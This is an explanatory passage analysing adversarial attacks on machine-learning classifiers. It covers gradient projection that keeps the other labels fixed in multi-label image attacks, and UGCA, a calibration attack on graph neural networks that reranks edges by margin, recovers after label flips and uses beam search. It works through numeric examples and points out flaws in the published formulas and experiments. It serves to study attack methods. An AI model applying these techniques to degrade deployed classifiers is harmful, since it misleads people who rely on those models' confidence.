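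In one example, an ordinary attack on "bicycle" also removed the label "person" once the budget exceeded 0.125. Adding a loss can help hold the other labels in place, but its gradient often pointed almost directly against the gradient of the attack, so the two largely cancelled out. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate labels that often appear together, which makes it hard to change one without changing the other. The problem grows with the number of labels, and one of the datasets has 9,600.

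Their solution is to remove from each step the part that would affect the other labels. Let t be the gradient of the loss on the labels under attack, and g the gradient of the loss on the labels that should stay fixed. Multiplying a step by the matrix

P = I − g gᵀ / ‖g‖²

removes its component along g. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a step unchanged. Applied to t, this gives

Pt = t − (t · g / ‖g‖²) g

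The result is orthogonal to g, so a step in this direction leaves the loss on the fixed labels unchanged to first order.

Take an input with just two numbers, (a, b) = (1, 1), and let the loss on the fixed labels be (a² + b²) / 2. At this point the loss is 1 and its gradient is g = (1, 1). Let the attack's gradient be t = (3, 1). Then t · g = 4 and ‖g‖² = 2, so

Pt = (3, 1) − 2 · (1, 1) = (1, −1)

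A step of 0.1 times this direction leads to (1.1, 0.9), where the loss on the fixed labels is 1.01. A step of the same length along t would have raised that loss to about 1.19. However, the projected step makes only about 45% as much progress on the attack's own loss as the step along t.

The protection weakens as the step gets longer because it relies on a first-order estimate. Moving s times (1, −1) gives a loss of 1 + s², so a step of 0.5 raises the loss from 1 to 1.25. Splitting that step into ten equal parts and recomputing g before each one would raise it to 1.025. Mahmood and Elhamifar also repeat the calculation at every iteration.

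Their formula for the actual step differs slightly from the projection above. They limit the largest change to any pixel, so they first replace t with its signs and then project:

e = ε · Pν / ‖Pν‖∞, where ν = sign(t)

and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry. This is not always the best direction. In the example, the signs of t are (1, 1), which is parallel to g, so the projection leaves nothing, even though (1, −1) would still work. With g = (2, 1), the projected signs point in exactly the opposite direction to the projected gradient. Such failures should be much rarer in real images, where irregularities across thousands of pixels tend to average out. Mahmood and Elhamifar report that holding the other labels' loss constant made their attack considerably stronger than the penalty did.

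Even a perfect projection would not guarantee that every fixed label stays predicted, because g comes from a single loss summed over all of them. Suppose two of these labels have probability 0.6 each. Their combined loss is −log(0.6) − log(0.6), or about 1.02. If the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.80, the combined loss stays the same, because 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.6 × 0.6, but the first label is no longer predicted because its probability is below 0.5.

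Keeping every other label fixed can also be the wrong aim. If an attack removes "vehicle" but leaves "car", the contradiction could reveal the attack. Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore use a dictionary of word relationships to find which related labels must also change, and keep only the rest fixed.

For a classifier that picks one class, the same idea would mean preserving the margin between the top two classes, which could suit an attack on explanations. An underconfidence attack has to reduce that margin at first, but near a tie it could in principle hold the margin steady while lowering both classes' scores.

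### Guarantees, queries and dead ends

| Method | Is the original class guaranteed? | Work for each input | How it can get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with rejection | Yes | One query per proposal, up to 1,000 | Few proposals pass near the boundary |
| Halving the step (ACE) | Yes | One gradient and up to 15 class checks | Every step in the chosen direction flips the class |
| Synonyms with rejection | Yes | Up to 15 class checks per word, plus explanations | No synonym both passes and improves the result |
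| Output penalty | No | Hundreds or thousands of gradient steps | The two terms cancel out |
| Gradient projection | No, only approximate for small steps | Two gradients per step | The two gradients are parallel |

The guarantees hold for a deterministic model and for the exact input that the attacker tested.

Adding a class test to a penalty or projection ensures that the attack only returns an input that keeps the original class. If the attacker tests only the final result, one late flip can waste the whole run. It is better to test at every step and store the best input that still has the original class. The search can then cross the class boundary without losing a valid result, and some attacks let the class flip and then recover it. The test adds one model run per step, or none if the attack already computes the model's output for that input.

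Graph attacks can't use all of these methods. ACE's halving wouldn't work because an edge can't be halved. A projected gradient would make fractional changes to many edges at once. The attacker would then have to round these to whole edges, which could undo the protection of the predicted class. Rejecting one candidate and trying the next, as TextExplanationFooler does with synonyms, suits graphs best. In the earlier example of a node with a margin of 0.10, the attacker would reject the edge that flips the class and accept the next one.

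Rejection tests are harder to use when there are many candidate changes. TextExplanationFooler has at most 15 candidates for each word, but a node in a graph of several thousand papers has several thousand possible edges. Testing every edge would take one model run per edge, and the attacker would have to repeat this after every accepted change. Testing edges in order of gradient size takes fewer runs, but near the decision boundary the first ones will often change the predicted class.

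## Reranking candidate changes by the margin they would leave

To save compute, UGCA uses a gradient to estimate the margin each candidate edge would leave, instead of running the model on thousands of them. It then multiplies each edge's predicted benefit by its estimated margin and sorts the edges by the result. No edge is rejected because of its estimate, but one likely to flip the class should drop down the list. The formula that Dang and colleagues give often puts the edges in a sensible order, but it can also put some of the worst edges first.

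### Estimating the margin

Let m be the predicted class and n the runner-up. The reranking term is the current margin plus a first-order estimate of how much a candidate edge would change it:

R = (pₘ − pₙ) + ∂(pₘ − pₙ)/∂Aᵢⱼ · ΔAᵢⱼ

ΔAᵢⱼ is again the proposed change to one entry of the adjacency matrix. If R is above zero, class m should stay ahead of class n, and if it is below zero, the attacker should expect a flip.

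The earlier biology example has only two classes, so the margin is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of "biology". The paper starts with p = 0.80 and a margin of 0.60. For the first edge to a physics paper, the slope of p is about −0.27, so the slope of the margin is about −0.53 and R is about 0.07. This correctly predicts that the class stays the same, although the true margin is 0.20. For the second such edge, the margin starts at 0.20 and its slope is −0.30, so R is −0.10. This correctly predicts that the class flips, although the true margin is −0.04.

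Dang and colleagues write Aᵢⱼ where the formula above has ΔAᵢⱼ, but they define it as the proposed change. The current entry is 0 for every edge the attacker might add, so using it instead would make R equal the current margin for all those edges, and R couldn't change their order.

### The product score

At each step, UGCA ranks the candidates like this:

1. Run the model on the current graph to get the class probabilities.
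2. Compute the gradient of the attack's loss, which gives a predicted benefit ΔL for each candidate edge.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin, which gives R for each candidate.
4. Multiply the two to get a score, S = ΔL · R.
5. Sort the candidates from the highest S to the lowest and take the first few.

For an underconfidence attack, the loss is the KL divergence from the uniform output, and the benefit is how far an edge lowers it.

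Dang and colleagues illustrate the method with a small graph in which one edge has the most influence on the objective but would probably flip the class. That edge has a negative R, so multiplying its score by R reverses the sign, and two safer edges move ahead of it. A true margin is never more than 1, so an accurate R shrinks every score. The useful edges that keep the class gain only because their scores shrink less, although Dang and colleagues describe the term as amplifying them.

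When the predicted class is far ahead, R hardly affects the order. Two edges that would leave margins of 0.70 and 0.78 have nearly the same multiplier, so their order depends on the benefit. If the margins would be 0.02 and 0.06, the second edge has three times the multiplier of the first. R therefore has the most influence near the decision boundary, where the predicted class is most likely to change.

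### Four candidate edges

Suppose a node has probabilities of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 for three classes, so the first class is predicted and the margin is 0.08. The attacker can choose among four edges. To separate the effects of the formula from errors in the gradient, assume every estimate is exact.

| Edge | Probabilities after the change | Fall in KL loss | R | S | Rank by S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
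| a | 0.36, 0.40, 0.24 | 0.104 | −0.04 | −0.0041 | 4 |
| b | 0.42, 0.40, 0.18 | 0.066 | 0.02 | 0.0013 | 3 |
| c | 0.46, 0.40, 0.14 | 0.026 | 0.06 | 0.0015 | 2 |
| d | 0.44, 0.48, 0.08 | −0.058 | −0.04 | 0.0023 | 1 |

Edge a lowers the loss most but flips the class. An attack that ranked edges by benefit alone would choose it, but ranking by the product correctly puts it last.

The best choice is edge b, which keeps the class and lowers the loss by 0.066. Edge c also keeps the class but lowers the loss less than half as much. Reranking by margin still places c above b because c leaves a margin three times as wide.

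Edge d should never be chosen, because it moves probability from the first and third classes to the second, which raises the KL loss and changes the predicted class. But its benefit and its R are both negative, so their product is positive and d ranks first.

### Why edge c beats edge b

Edges b and c both move probability from the first class to the third, 0.06 in one case and 0.02 in the other. Suppose that the benefit of such an edge is proportional to the amount d that it moves, and that the margin before the change is M. The score is then proportional to

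d · (M − d)

which is highest at d = M/2. The product therefore favours an edge that uses up half of the remaining margin. With a margin of 0.08, the ideal amount is 0.04. Edges b and c are equally far from it and would tie. Edge c wins here because the KL loss falls more slowly as the output becomes more even, so b moves three times as much probability but lowers the loss only about 2.6 times as much.

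If edges of every size were available, the attack would halve the margin at each step, from 0.08 to 0.04, then 0.02 and so on. After five changes the margin would be 0.0025. The attack would get close to the boundary without crossing it.

This caution is useful when the estimates are unreliable. If the true margins were 0.03 lower than the estimates, edge b would flip the class and edge c would still leave a margin of 0.03. But the formula applies the same caution whether or not the estimates are reliable, and whether the attacker has four changes left or only one. On the last change there is no reason to save margin for later, so edge b is better if the estimate is reliable.

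### When two negatives make a positive

The problem with edge d gets worse as the flip gets larger. An edge leading to probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 would raise the KL loss by 0.227 and have an R of −0.45. Its score would be about 0.10, more than sixty times that of edge c. Such edges may well be common, since a node near the boundary can usually connect to many nodes in the runner-up class.

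The exact order in the table depends on the assumption of perfect estimates. UGCA estimates ΔL from the gradient at the starting point rather than from the actual fall in the loss. If the probabilities changed in a straight line, the estimated falls for the four edges would be 0.166, 0.083, 0.028 and −0.041. Edges b and c would then tie, with d just behind them. The larger flip would still come first, with about eleven times their score.

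Reversing the sign of ΔL doesn't stop the top-ranked edge from flipping the class. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives the same sign rule as FGA for an attack that tries to raise a loss. UGCA tries to lower its loss, so it needs the opposite rule. Yet Dang and colleagues define ΔL as the derivative of the loss, and their pseudocode sorts the scores from highest to lowest. Taken literally, this would favour added edges that raise the loss. The table avoids this by treating ΔL as the predicted fall in the loss. With the literal sign, all four scores would change sign and edge a would come first, but it also flips the class.

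The overconfidence attack has the same problem near the boundary. Its benefit is the rise in the predicted class's probability. From the same starting point, an edge that changes the class probabilities to 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10 has a benefit of 0.08 and an R of 0.22, so its score is about 0.018. An edge that changes them to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 has a benefit of −0.18 and an R of −0.30, so its score is 0.054. The second edge ranks first, even though it flips the class and lowers the probability the attack is supposed to raise. Without the reranking term, the attack would have chosen the first edge.

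This analysis assumes the formula as printed. The code Dang and colleagues released may handle the signs differently or exclude harmful edges before multiplying. In their experiments, UGCA lowered confidence and reranking usually made it stronger, so the fault in the formula didn't ruin the attack. One reason may be that many nodes start far from the boundary, where every R is positive. Another may be that UGCA tries several of the top edges at each step, up to five in their runtime analysis, so it can still try a good edge ranked below a bad one. With thousands of candidates, though, harmful flips could fill all five places.

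### Filtering before ranking

The simplest correction is to drop every candidate with R below zero and rank the rest by benefit. In the example, this removes a and d and selects b.

The attacker can also require a minimum margin above zero to allow for errors in the estimate. With a minimum of 0.03, the attacker would reject b and select c. Ranking by the product also puts c ahead of b, but a minimum lets the attacker set the amount of caution directly and relax it for the last change.

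| Ranking rule | First choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest benefit | a | Flips the class |
| Product S | d | Flips the class and raises the loss |
| Product, with negative R set to zero | c | Keeps the class, small fall in loss |
| Drop R below zero, then largest benefit | b | Keeps the class, larger fall in loss |
| Drop R below 0.03, then largest benefit | c | Keeps the class, with room for error |

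Setting negative values of R to zero fixes the double negative without changing much else in UGCA, but it keeps the preference for c over b.

A filter can remove every candidate, forcing the attack to stop or accept a temporary flip. It may also discard a safe edge, since R is only an estimate. Ranking by the product keeps every candidate and only changes their order. That suits UGCA, which can try to recover the original class after a flip, but a highly ranked edge may still be unsafe.

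### A third class can overtake

R compares the predicted class only with the current runner-up. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, and an edge would change them to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.37. The estimated margin over the old runner-up grows from 0.06 to 0.35 − 0.28 = 0.07, but the predicted class changes because the third class now has the highest probability. The KL loss also falls slightly, so this edge gets a positive score and passes the filter.

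This matters particularly for UGCA because its underconfidence attack pushes the output toward a uniform distribution. As the probabilities even out, every class gets close to the top one, and the original runner-up becomes a poor predictor of which class will overtake it.

*Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) uses a better margin. Its method explains a graph network's predictions by changing edges, and part of it tries to make the network predict a chosen class. For one chosen class c, the term it maximises is

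min( p꜀ − max pₜ, κ ), with the maximum over all classes t other than c

where the probabilities come from the changed graph and κ is a fixed limit. Whichever class has become the strongest rival counts, so in the example above the margin would be 0.35 − 0.37 = −0.02, which reveals the flip.

The limit κ would also reduce the advantage R gives to wide margins. If R were capped at 0.02, edges b and c would have the same multiplier and b would rank above c. Edge d would still rank first, so UGCA would need the filter as well.

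Estimating this stricter margin from gradients takes more computation. The attacker needs the gradient of the predicted class's lead over each rival class and then takes the smallest estimated lead. With seven classes, that means six leads instead of one. Tracking only the two or three highest-scoring rivals would take less computation, but a lower-scoring class could still overtake the predicted class.

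### A whole edge is a long step

Even a margin that covers every class can be wrong if it is estimated from a gradient. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) points out that gradient-based attacks assume the gradient stays the same while an edge goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In the biology example, the slope for the first new edge is −0.27 at a weight of 0, −0.20 at 0.5 and −0.15 at 1. The average of these slopes gives an estimated probability of 0.596, close to the true value of 0.60, whereas the slope at 0 alone gives 0.53.

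The errors there were harmless because R was lower than the true margin. When an edge is removed, R can be higher than the true margin. After the first physics edge, the paper has neighbours with values 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and its margin is 0.20. The slope of p for an edge to a 0.9 neighbour is 0.075, so for removing that edge R is 0.20 − 2 · 0.075 = 0.05. This positive value suggests that the class is safe, but the average actually becomes (0.9 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.50, which is a tie.

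In this simplified network, the difference arises because each neighbour has less influence when the neighbourhood is larger. Adding an edge enlarges the neighbourhood, so the slope at the start exaggerates the effect, while removing an edge shrinks it, so the slope understates the effect. R is therefore too low for additions that lower the margin and too high for removals that lower it. A real network also has learned weights and several layers, which could strengthen or reverse this pattern.

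Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, state as a formal proposition that choosing edges by gradient isn't guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective. The proposition doesn't show how often the gradient fails. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, give cases in which the gradient predicts that the loss will fall but it rises. They also found many pairs of edges that lower the loss separately but raise it together.

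UGCA partly avoids this second problem because it applies each selected edge to a separate copy of the graph and computes new gradients before adding another. R therefore doesn't have to predict the joint effect of two new edges, but it can't identify an edge that would be useful only in combination with another.

### Running the model on a shortlist

Running the model on the changed graph, called a forward pass, gives the exact probability of every class. This accounts for the full size of the step and for any third class, but there are many candidates to test. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* limits the work by using the gradient only to select a fixed number of promising edges, then examines those more closely in batches.

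For a calibration attack, the attacker could select the 20 best edges by gradient, run the model on all 20 changed graphs, discard any whose predicted class has changed, and keep the one with the lowest loss. With 3,000 candidates, this takes 20 model evaluations per step instead of 3,000. In the four-edge example the attacker would choose b, and in the third-class example the attacker would reject the edge that R wrongly allows.

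*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) already uses a similar combination to attack explanations. It scores edges by their importance, builds changed graphs from different sets of additions and deletions, and keeps a graph only if the model still classifies it correctly and it passes a statistical test comparing it with the original. The class test checks for the true class, not the originally predicted one.

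Exact evaluation can also replace the gradient altogether. Zhang and colleagues try to make a graph network's predictions more biased against one group of people without a noticeable change in how well the network performs. They score each candidate edge by flipping it and measuring the actual change in bias:

r(u, v) = bias after flipping edge (u, v) − bias before

They compute this on a simplified stand-in for the target network, using a faster calculation. Their problem resembles a calibration attack in that one quantity should change while another stays nearly constant. However, their second constraint limits the change in the model's overall loss on the training nodes. This is weaker than the label constraint because individual nodes can still change class.

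Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluate whole sets of edge changes with forward passes. Their attack starts with random sets, then combines and alters the most successful ones to make new sets. To save time, it joins many changed graphs into one large graph with separate parts and evaluates them all in a single forward pass. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. The gain can't be credited to exact evaluation alone, because the attack also searches more widely than a gradient method. The objective was to flip classes, but the attack can use any objective the attacker can calculate, including one that rejects sets of changes that flip the class.

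The attacker still needs a good way to choose the shortlist. If the attacker picks the 20 edges with the largest benefit near the boundary, all 20 may flip the class. Filtering by R first would remove many of those edges with little computation, and the forward pass would then detect the flips that R missed.

After UGCA selects its top edges, it runs the model on each new graph and sorts the graphs by the probability of the original class. The same output shows whether the predicted class has flipped, so UGCA could reject flipped graphs at that point without extra model runs. Instead, it keeps them in the search and changes its loss when it works on one of them.

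## Recovering the class after a flip, with beam search

When an edge changes the target node's predicted class, UGCA can keep the altered graph and use the next edge to restore the original class. It then returns to lowering confidence. This can produce graphs that an attack rejecting every flip would miss. However, recovery uses part of the budget and sometimes fails.

### Switching between two losses

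At each step, Dang and colleagues minimise

β · L + (1 − β) · (−log pₖ)

L is the attack's usual loss, which for an underconfidence attack is the KL divergence from the uniform output. The second part is the recovery loss, the negative log of pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of the originally predicted class k. The weight β is 1 while the predicted class is k and 0 after a flip, so the attack uses only one of the two losses at a time.

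The biology example shows how the switch works. The paper starts with a probability of 2.4 / 3 = 0.80 for biology. The attacker can add up to five edges, either to physics papers with a value of 0 or to biology papers with a value of 0.9, and can't make any other changes. For simplicity, the example omits the reranking term.

| Edge | β | Linked paper | Probability of biology | Predicted class afterwards |
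|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Physics | 2.4 / 4 = 0.60 | Biology |
| 2 | 1 | Physics | 2.4 / 5 = 0.48 | Physics |
| 3 | 0 | Biology | 3.3 / 6 = 0.55 | Biology |
| 4 | 1 | Physics | 3.3 / 7 = 0.47 | Physics |
| 5 | 0 | Biology | 4.2 / 8 = 0.525 | Biology |

The second edge flips the class, so β becomes 0 and the attack searches for an edge that makes biology more likely. Linking to a biology paper lowers the recovery loss from 0.73 to 0.60 and restores the class. β goes back to 1 and the attack resumes, then the class flips and is restored again. The final confidence is 0.525.

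### What a temporary flip can gain

An attack that rejected every flip and accepted only improvements would stop at 0.60. The attacker could reach the third graph in the table without a flip by adding the biology paper before the second physics paper. The probability would then go from 0.60 to 0.66 to 0.55, so the attacker would have to accept a temporary rise in confidence.

Glover and Hao, in *The Case for Strategic Oscillation*, built a small problem with the same trap. Every variable is 0 or 1 and each move flips one of them, much as an edit to a graph flips one entry of the adjacency matrix. With four variables, the task is to

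maximise 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄

subject to 3x₁ ≤ x₂ + x₃ + x₄

The search starts with every variable at 0 and a score of 0. The best permitted solution has every variable at 1 and a score of 1. A search that stays within the constraint has to change x₁ last, so its score first falls to −1, −2 and −3. A search that may break the constraint can change x₁ first, which gives a score of 4 but breaks the constraint by 3. Changing the other variables then reduces the violation one unit at a time until the search reaches the best permitted solution. Glover and Hao designed the problem to defeat searches that stay within the constraint, so it doesn't show how common such problems are.

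In some problems, a search that obeys the constraint at every step cannot reach the best solution. Glover (2007), in *Infeasible/feasible search trajectories and directional rounding in integer programming*, shows that routes through infeasible solutions, which violate the constraint, are more dependable. He proves that for bounded linear problems with whole-number variables, a search can start from a suitable infeasible point and reach the best solution while remaining infeasible until the last step. The theorem doesn't cover graph networks, whose class boundaries are generally not linear.

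Vehicle routing also provides some experimental evidence. *A reinforcement learning guided hybrid evolutionary algorithm* (2024) compares a search that visits both permitted and forbidden solutions with a version restricted to permitted ones. On one set of 36 test problems, the unrestricted search had a better average result on 30 and a worse one on 3. Its best result was better on 6 problems and tied on the other 30. Visiting forbidden solutions therefore made good results more consistent, but only occasionally improved the best one.

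### What recovery costs

Recovering the class uses up much of a small budget. In the biology example, the first edge lowers confidence by 0.20, the next two together by 0.05, and the last two by 0.025. With a budget of four edges, the attack would end on a flipped graph, and the attacker would have to return to the graph with three. A flip on the last edge is always wasted, so the attack should reject flips there.

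Recovery can also undo the attack if the attacker can remove edges added earlier. Based on the gradient after the second edge, removing a physics paper would raise the probability of biology by an estimated 0.096, and adding a biology paper would raise it by 0.084. Removal therefore ranks higher under the recovery loss, and it returns confidence to 0.60. The attack could then add and remove physics papers until the budget ran out. Dang and colleagues' pseudocode has no rule against reversing an earlier change.

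Glover and Hao avoid this with a different rule. While the constraint is broken, their search considers the moves that reduce the violation and picks the one that harms the objective least. Under this rule, the attacker would add the biology paper, because it restores the class at a confidence of 0.55 instead of 0.60. Their search also breaks the constraint only when no permitted move improves the objective, whereas UGCA can cross the boundary while useful permitted edges remain.

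The reranking term also causes a problem during recovery. Dang and colleagues describe it as part of the attacking mode, but their pseudocode applies it in both modes. The term measures the lead of the currently predicted class, which after a flip is the wrong class. An edge that should restore the original class therefore has a positive benefit but a negative R, so its score is negative and it drops down the list. The attack should either leave out reranking during recovery or measure the original class's lead.

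### Feasibility restoration

Optimisation researchers used this kind of switch long before UGCA. Puchinin, Stonyakin and colleagues trace it to a 1967 paper by Boris Polyak in *Subgradient methods with variants of Polyak step-size for quasi-convex optimization* (2023). *About some works of Boris Polyak on convergence of gradient methods* (2023) describes the rule as improving the objective when the constraint is close enough to being satisfied, and otherwise taking a step that improves the constraint.

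A solution is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and many modern solvers have a feasibility restoration phase. *Implementing a unified solver for nonlinearly constrained optimization* (2024) describes a version that starts when the solver's local approximation of the problem has no feasible solution. The solver then minimises the constraint violation instead of the original objective until the approximation has a feasible solution again.

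The method in *A trust-region method for derivative-free nonlinear constrained stochastic optimization* (2017) is closer to UGCA. It has one mode for minimising the objective and another for restoring feasibility, and it switches whenever the current point appears to cross the boundary. Noisy measurements can make it accept a point that later turns out to be infeasible. In restoration mode, a parameter steers the search towards the interior of the feasible region so that it doesn't stop at the edge. UGCA could similarly continue the recovery until the original class led by a small minimum margin.

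These restoration methods aim to reduce the violation, but UGCA's recovery loss measures something slightly different. After a flip, the violation is the gap between the strongest rival's probability and pₖ. Raising pₖ doesn't always close that gap. Suppose the original class has a probability of 0.36 after a flip and the other two classes have 0.40 and 0.24. The attacker can choose between two edges:

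| | Original class | Second class | Third class | Recovery loss | Gap to strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the flip | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| First edge | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Second edge | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.05 | −0.02 |

The recovery loss favours the first edge, which leaves the wrong class as the top prediction. The second edge restores the original class and brings the output close to uniform, which is what an underconfidence attack needs. Minimising the gap would select the second edge.

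Even a better recovery loss couldn't guarantee that the attack recovers the class. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) notes that its algorithm's restoration phase may never find an acceptable point. A graph attack can also change only a limited number of edges, so recovering the class may take more changes than the budget allows.

### The wrong reference class

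Dang and colleagues use the original predicted class in the label constraint and in the text's definition of the recovery loss. But they define β by comparing the current prediction with the true class, and their pseudocode uses the true class for both that comparison and the recovery loss.

This makes no difference for a node that the model originally classified correctly. For a misclassified node, β is 0 before the attack changes anything. Suppose a node has the probabilities from the earlier animal example: 0.05 for cat (the true class), 0.51 for dog and 0.44 for toad. The table compares three versions of an underconfidence attack on this node.

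| Version | Loss at the first step | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the label constraint | KL divergence from uniform | Confidence in dog falls |
| Formula in the text | −log p(dog) | Confidence in dog rises |
| Pseudocode | −log p(cat) | The prediction moves towards cat |

The formula in the text turns the underconfidence attack into an overconfidence attack, while the pseudocode pushes the prediction toward the correct class, cat. If cat becomes the predicted class, the attack has broken the label constraint and made the prediction correct. β then becomes 1, and the attack starts lowering confidence in cat.

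With a model that is 80% accurate, this would affect one node in five. Saving the original predicted class at the start and using it in both places would fix the problem, and the attacker would no longer need to know the true class. The released code may already do this.

### Keeping several graphs at once

A greedy attack makes the change that looks best at each step and keeps only the resulting graph. It can't return to an earlier choice, so one bad edge can ruin the whole attack. Beam search keeps several graphs and extends each of them. UGCA stores them in a priority queue, a list that stays sorted by a score, which here is the probability of the original predicted class. With a beam width of B, it works like this:

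1. Put the original graph in the queue.
2. Take the B graphs at the top, or all of them if there are fewer than B.
3. For each graph, choose the attack loss or the recovery loss and use it to select B edges.
4. Apply each edge to a separate copy of the graph, run the model on it, and add the copy to the queue.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the number of rounds reaches the edge budget.
6. Return the graph at the top of the queue.

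In the biology example, a beam of two can get below 0.60 even if the attack rejects every flip. The search treats papers with the same value as a single candidate and keeps the best two new graphs each round. The first round gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.825, and the second gives 0.66 and 0.84. Adding a physics paper to the graph at 0.66 then gives 0.55, the same result as one cycle of flipping and recovery.

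Beam search and the recovery loss therefore partly solve the same problem. But a beam helps less if its graphs are too similar. A real node may have hundreds of nearly identical candidate edges, so the five best could all lead to much the same output. UGCA's printed loop also leaves each graph in the queue after extending it. If that graph still ranks near the top in the next round, the attack extends it again and produces the same copies.

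Dang and colleagues cap the beam width and the number of edges at 5, which they say limits the search to 3,125 graphs. This is 5⁵, the number of possible sequences if the attack chose among five edges at each of five steps and kept every result. The printed loop produces far fewer. It extends one graph in the first round and at most five in each later round, so it adds no more than

5 + 4 · (5 · 5) = 105

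graphs. This takes up to 21 gradient calculations for the loss, compared with 5 for the naive attack, plus a model run to score each new graph. Dang and colleagues argue that the extra cost is negligible on large graphs, where running the network takes most of the time. That is true of sorting the queue, but a beam also requires more runs of the network. The total time would stay about the same only if the attacker could do those runs in parallel.

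### Checking the class before returning a graph

The printed pseudocode returns the top graph without checking its predicted class. In an underconfidence attack, the top graph has the lowest probability for the original class, and it can easily be a flipped graph. In the first table, the graph with four edges has the lowest probability of biology, 0.47, but its predicted class is physics. The correct result is the graph with five edges, which has a 0.525 probability of biology.

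With more classes, the mistake can be much larger. Suppose a seven-class model gives the original class a probability of 0.15 on one graph and slightly less to each of the others. This is almost the best result an underconfidence attack can achieve. On another graph, the original class has a probability of 0.02 and a different class has 0.95. The second graph ranks higher, even though the predicted class has flipped and the model is very confident.

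The same ordering affects the search before the last step. Badly flipped graphs can fill the beam and push out graphs that still have the original class. To prevent this, the attacker could reserve some places for unflipped graphs and rank the flipped ones by how close they are to recovery.

Other searches that cross a constraint boundary store the best valid result separately. In *An Advanced Hybrid Quantum Tabu Search Approach to Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025), the search may continue from an infeasible solution, but only a feasible one can become the current best. Some switching methods especially need this safeguard. *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (2023) warns that one such method will probably end with solutions that violate some constraints, because its correction steps tend to stop at the boundary or just short of it.

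UGCA could do the same by saving a graph only if it keeps the original predicted class and has a lower attack loss than the last saved graph. The original graph can be the first one saved. If the attack finds nothing better, it should return the original and count the attempt as a failure.

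## What reranking and recovery add in the graph experiments

In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, UGCA lowered confidence further than the naive attack and failed on fewer nodes. Reranking strengthened UGCA slightly but fairly consistently. Adding the recovery loss weakened the attack more often than it strengthened it, and no experiment tested whether the loss helps when beam search is used.

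### The setup

The target is a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common kind of graph neural network. Dang and colleagues ran most of their tests on four citation networks (Cora, CoraML, Citeseer and PubMed). They also used OGBN-Arxiv (a much larger citation network), Physics (researchers linked by joint papers), Photo (products that people buy together) and Reddit (forum posts).

In the graph experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 60% of each dataset's nodes to training, 15% to validation, 12.5% to calibration and 12.5% to testing. After training the GCN, they used the calibration nodes to correct its probabilities, then attacked the test nodes. They repeated this with nine calibration methods. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. This makes every prediction more confident or less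 confident but never changes a predicted class.

The attacker has white-box access and can change only edges that touch the target node. Dang and colleagues measured the damage mainly by expected calibration error (ECE). They concentrated on underconfidence attacks because the naive version of these attacks had worked badly.

### One hundred nodes

One experiment compared four underconfidence attacks on 100 nodes. The random attack changes edges at the target node without using a gradient. FGA is the naive attack described earlier, which uses the margin objective of Obadinma and colleagues. IGA, the iterative gradient attack, comes from *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* and was designed to hide or create predicted links. Dang and colleagues gave IGA the same objective as FGA and applied the label constraint to both attacks.

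| Attack | Successes | Average fall in confidence | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 of 100 | 0.237 | 2.10 |
| IGA | 0 of 100 | 0 | 15,921 |
| FGA | 76 of 100 | 0.285 | 4.91 |
| UGCA | 100 of 100 | 0.364 | 9.54 |

UGCA had the largest effect and took about twice as long as FGA. IGA ran for almost four and a half hours and achieved nothing. Random changes succeeded on every node, so IGA probably failed because the adapted version didn't suit the task. Beating it is therefore weak evidence for UGCA.

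The random attack is a more informative comparison. It used no gradient but achieved about 65% of UGCA's fall in confidence. This makes sense in a graph with many classes, because a randomly chosen node usually belongs to a different class from the target. Linking the two dilutes the evidence for the target's predicted class, as the physics papers did in the biology example.

### What counts as a success

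Dang and colleagues don't define success in this experiment. It most likely means that the attack found at least one change that kept the predicted class, since the failures in their preliminary study were runs that ended early because of a label flip. Keeping the class can't be enough on its own, because IGA could then have scored 100 by returning every graph unchanged.

If so, the random result shows that every one of the 100 nodes had an acceptable change, so FGA's 24 failures came from its choice of edges. FGA might also succeed on all 100 nodes if it rejected any edge that flips the class and tried the next one, but Dang and colleagues didn't include that version. The comparison therefore shows that UGCA fixes FGA's failures, but not that reranking or recovery is needed to fix them.

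It is also unclear whether the average fall in confidence includes the failures. If it does, each failed run presumably counts as zero, and FGA's average of 0.285 rises to 0.285 / 0.76 = 0.375 over its 76 successes. If it doesn't, the average over all 100 nodes is 0.285 × 0.76 = 0.217.

| Average fall in confidence | If failures count as zero | If failures are left out |
|---|---|---|
| FGA, successful nodes | 0.375 | 0.285 |
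| FGA, all nodes | 0.285 | 0.217 |
| Random, all nodes | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| UGCA, all nodes | 0.364 | 0.364 |

In the right-hand column, FGA does worse than random changes over all 100 nodes. In the middle column, it does slightly better on its successes than UGCA does overall. The IGA entry is weak evidence for the middle column, because the reported figure is 0 and an average over no successes would be undefined, though the 0 could also be a placeholder.

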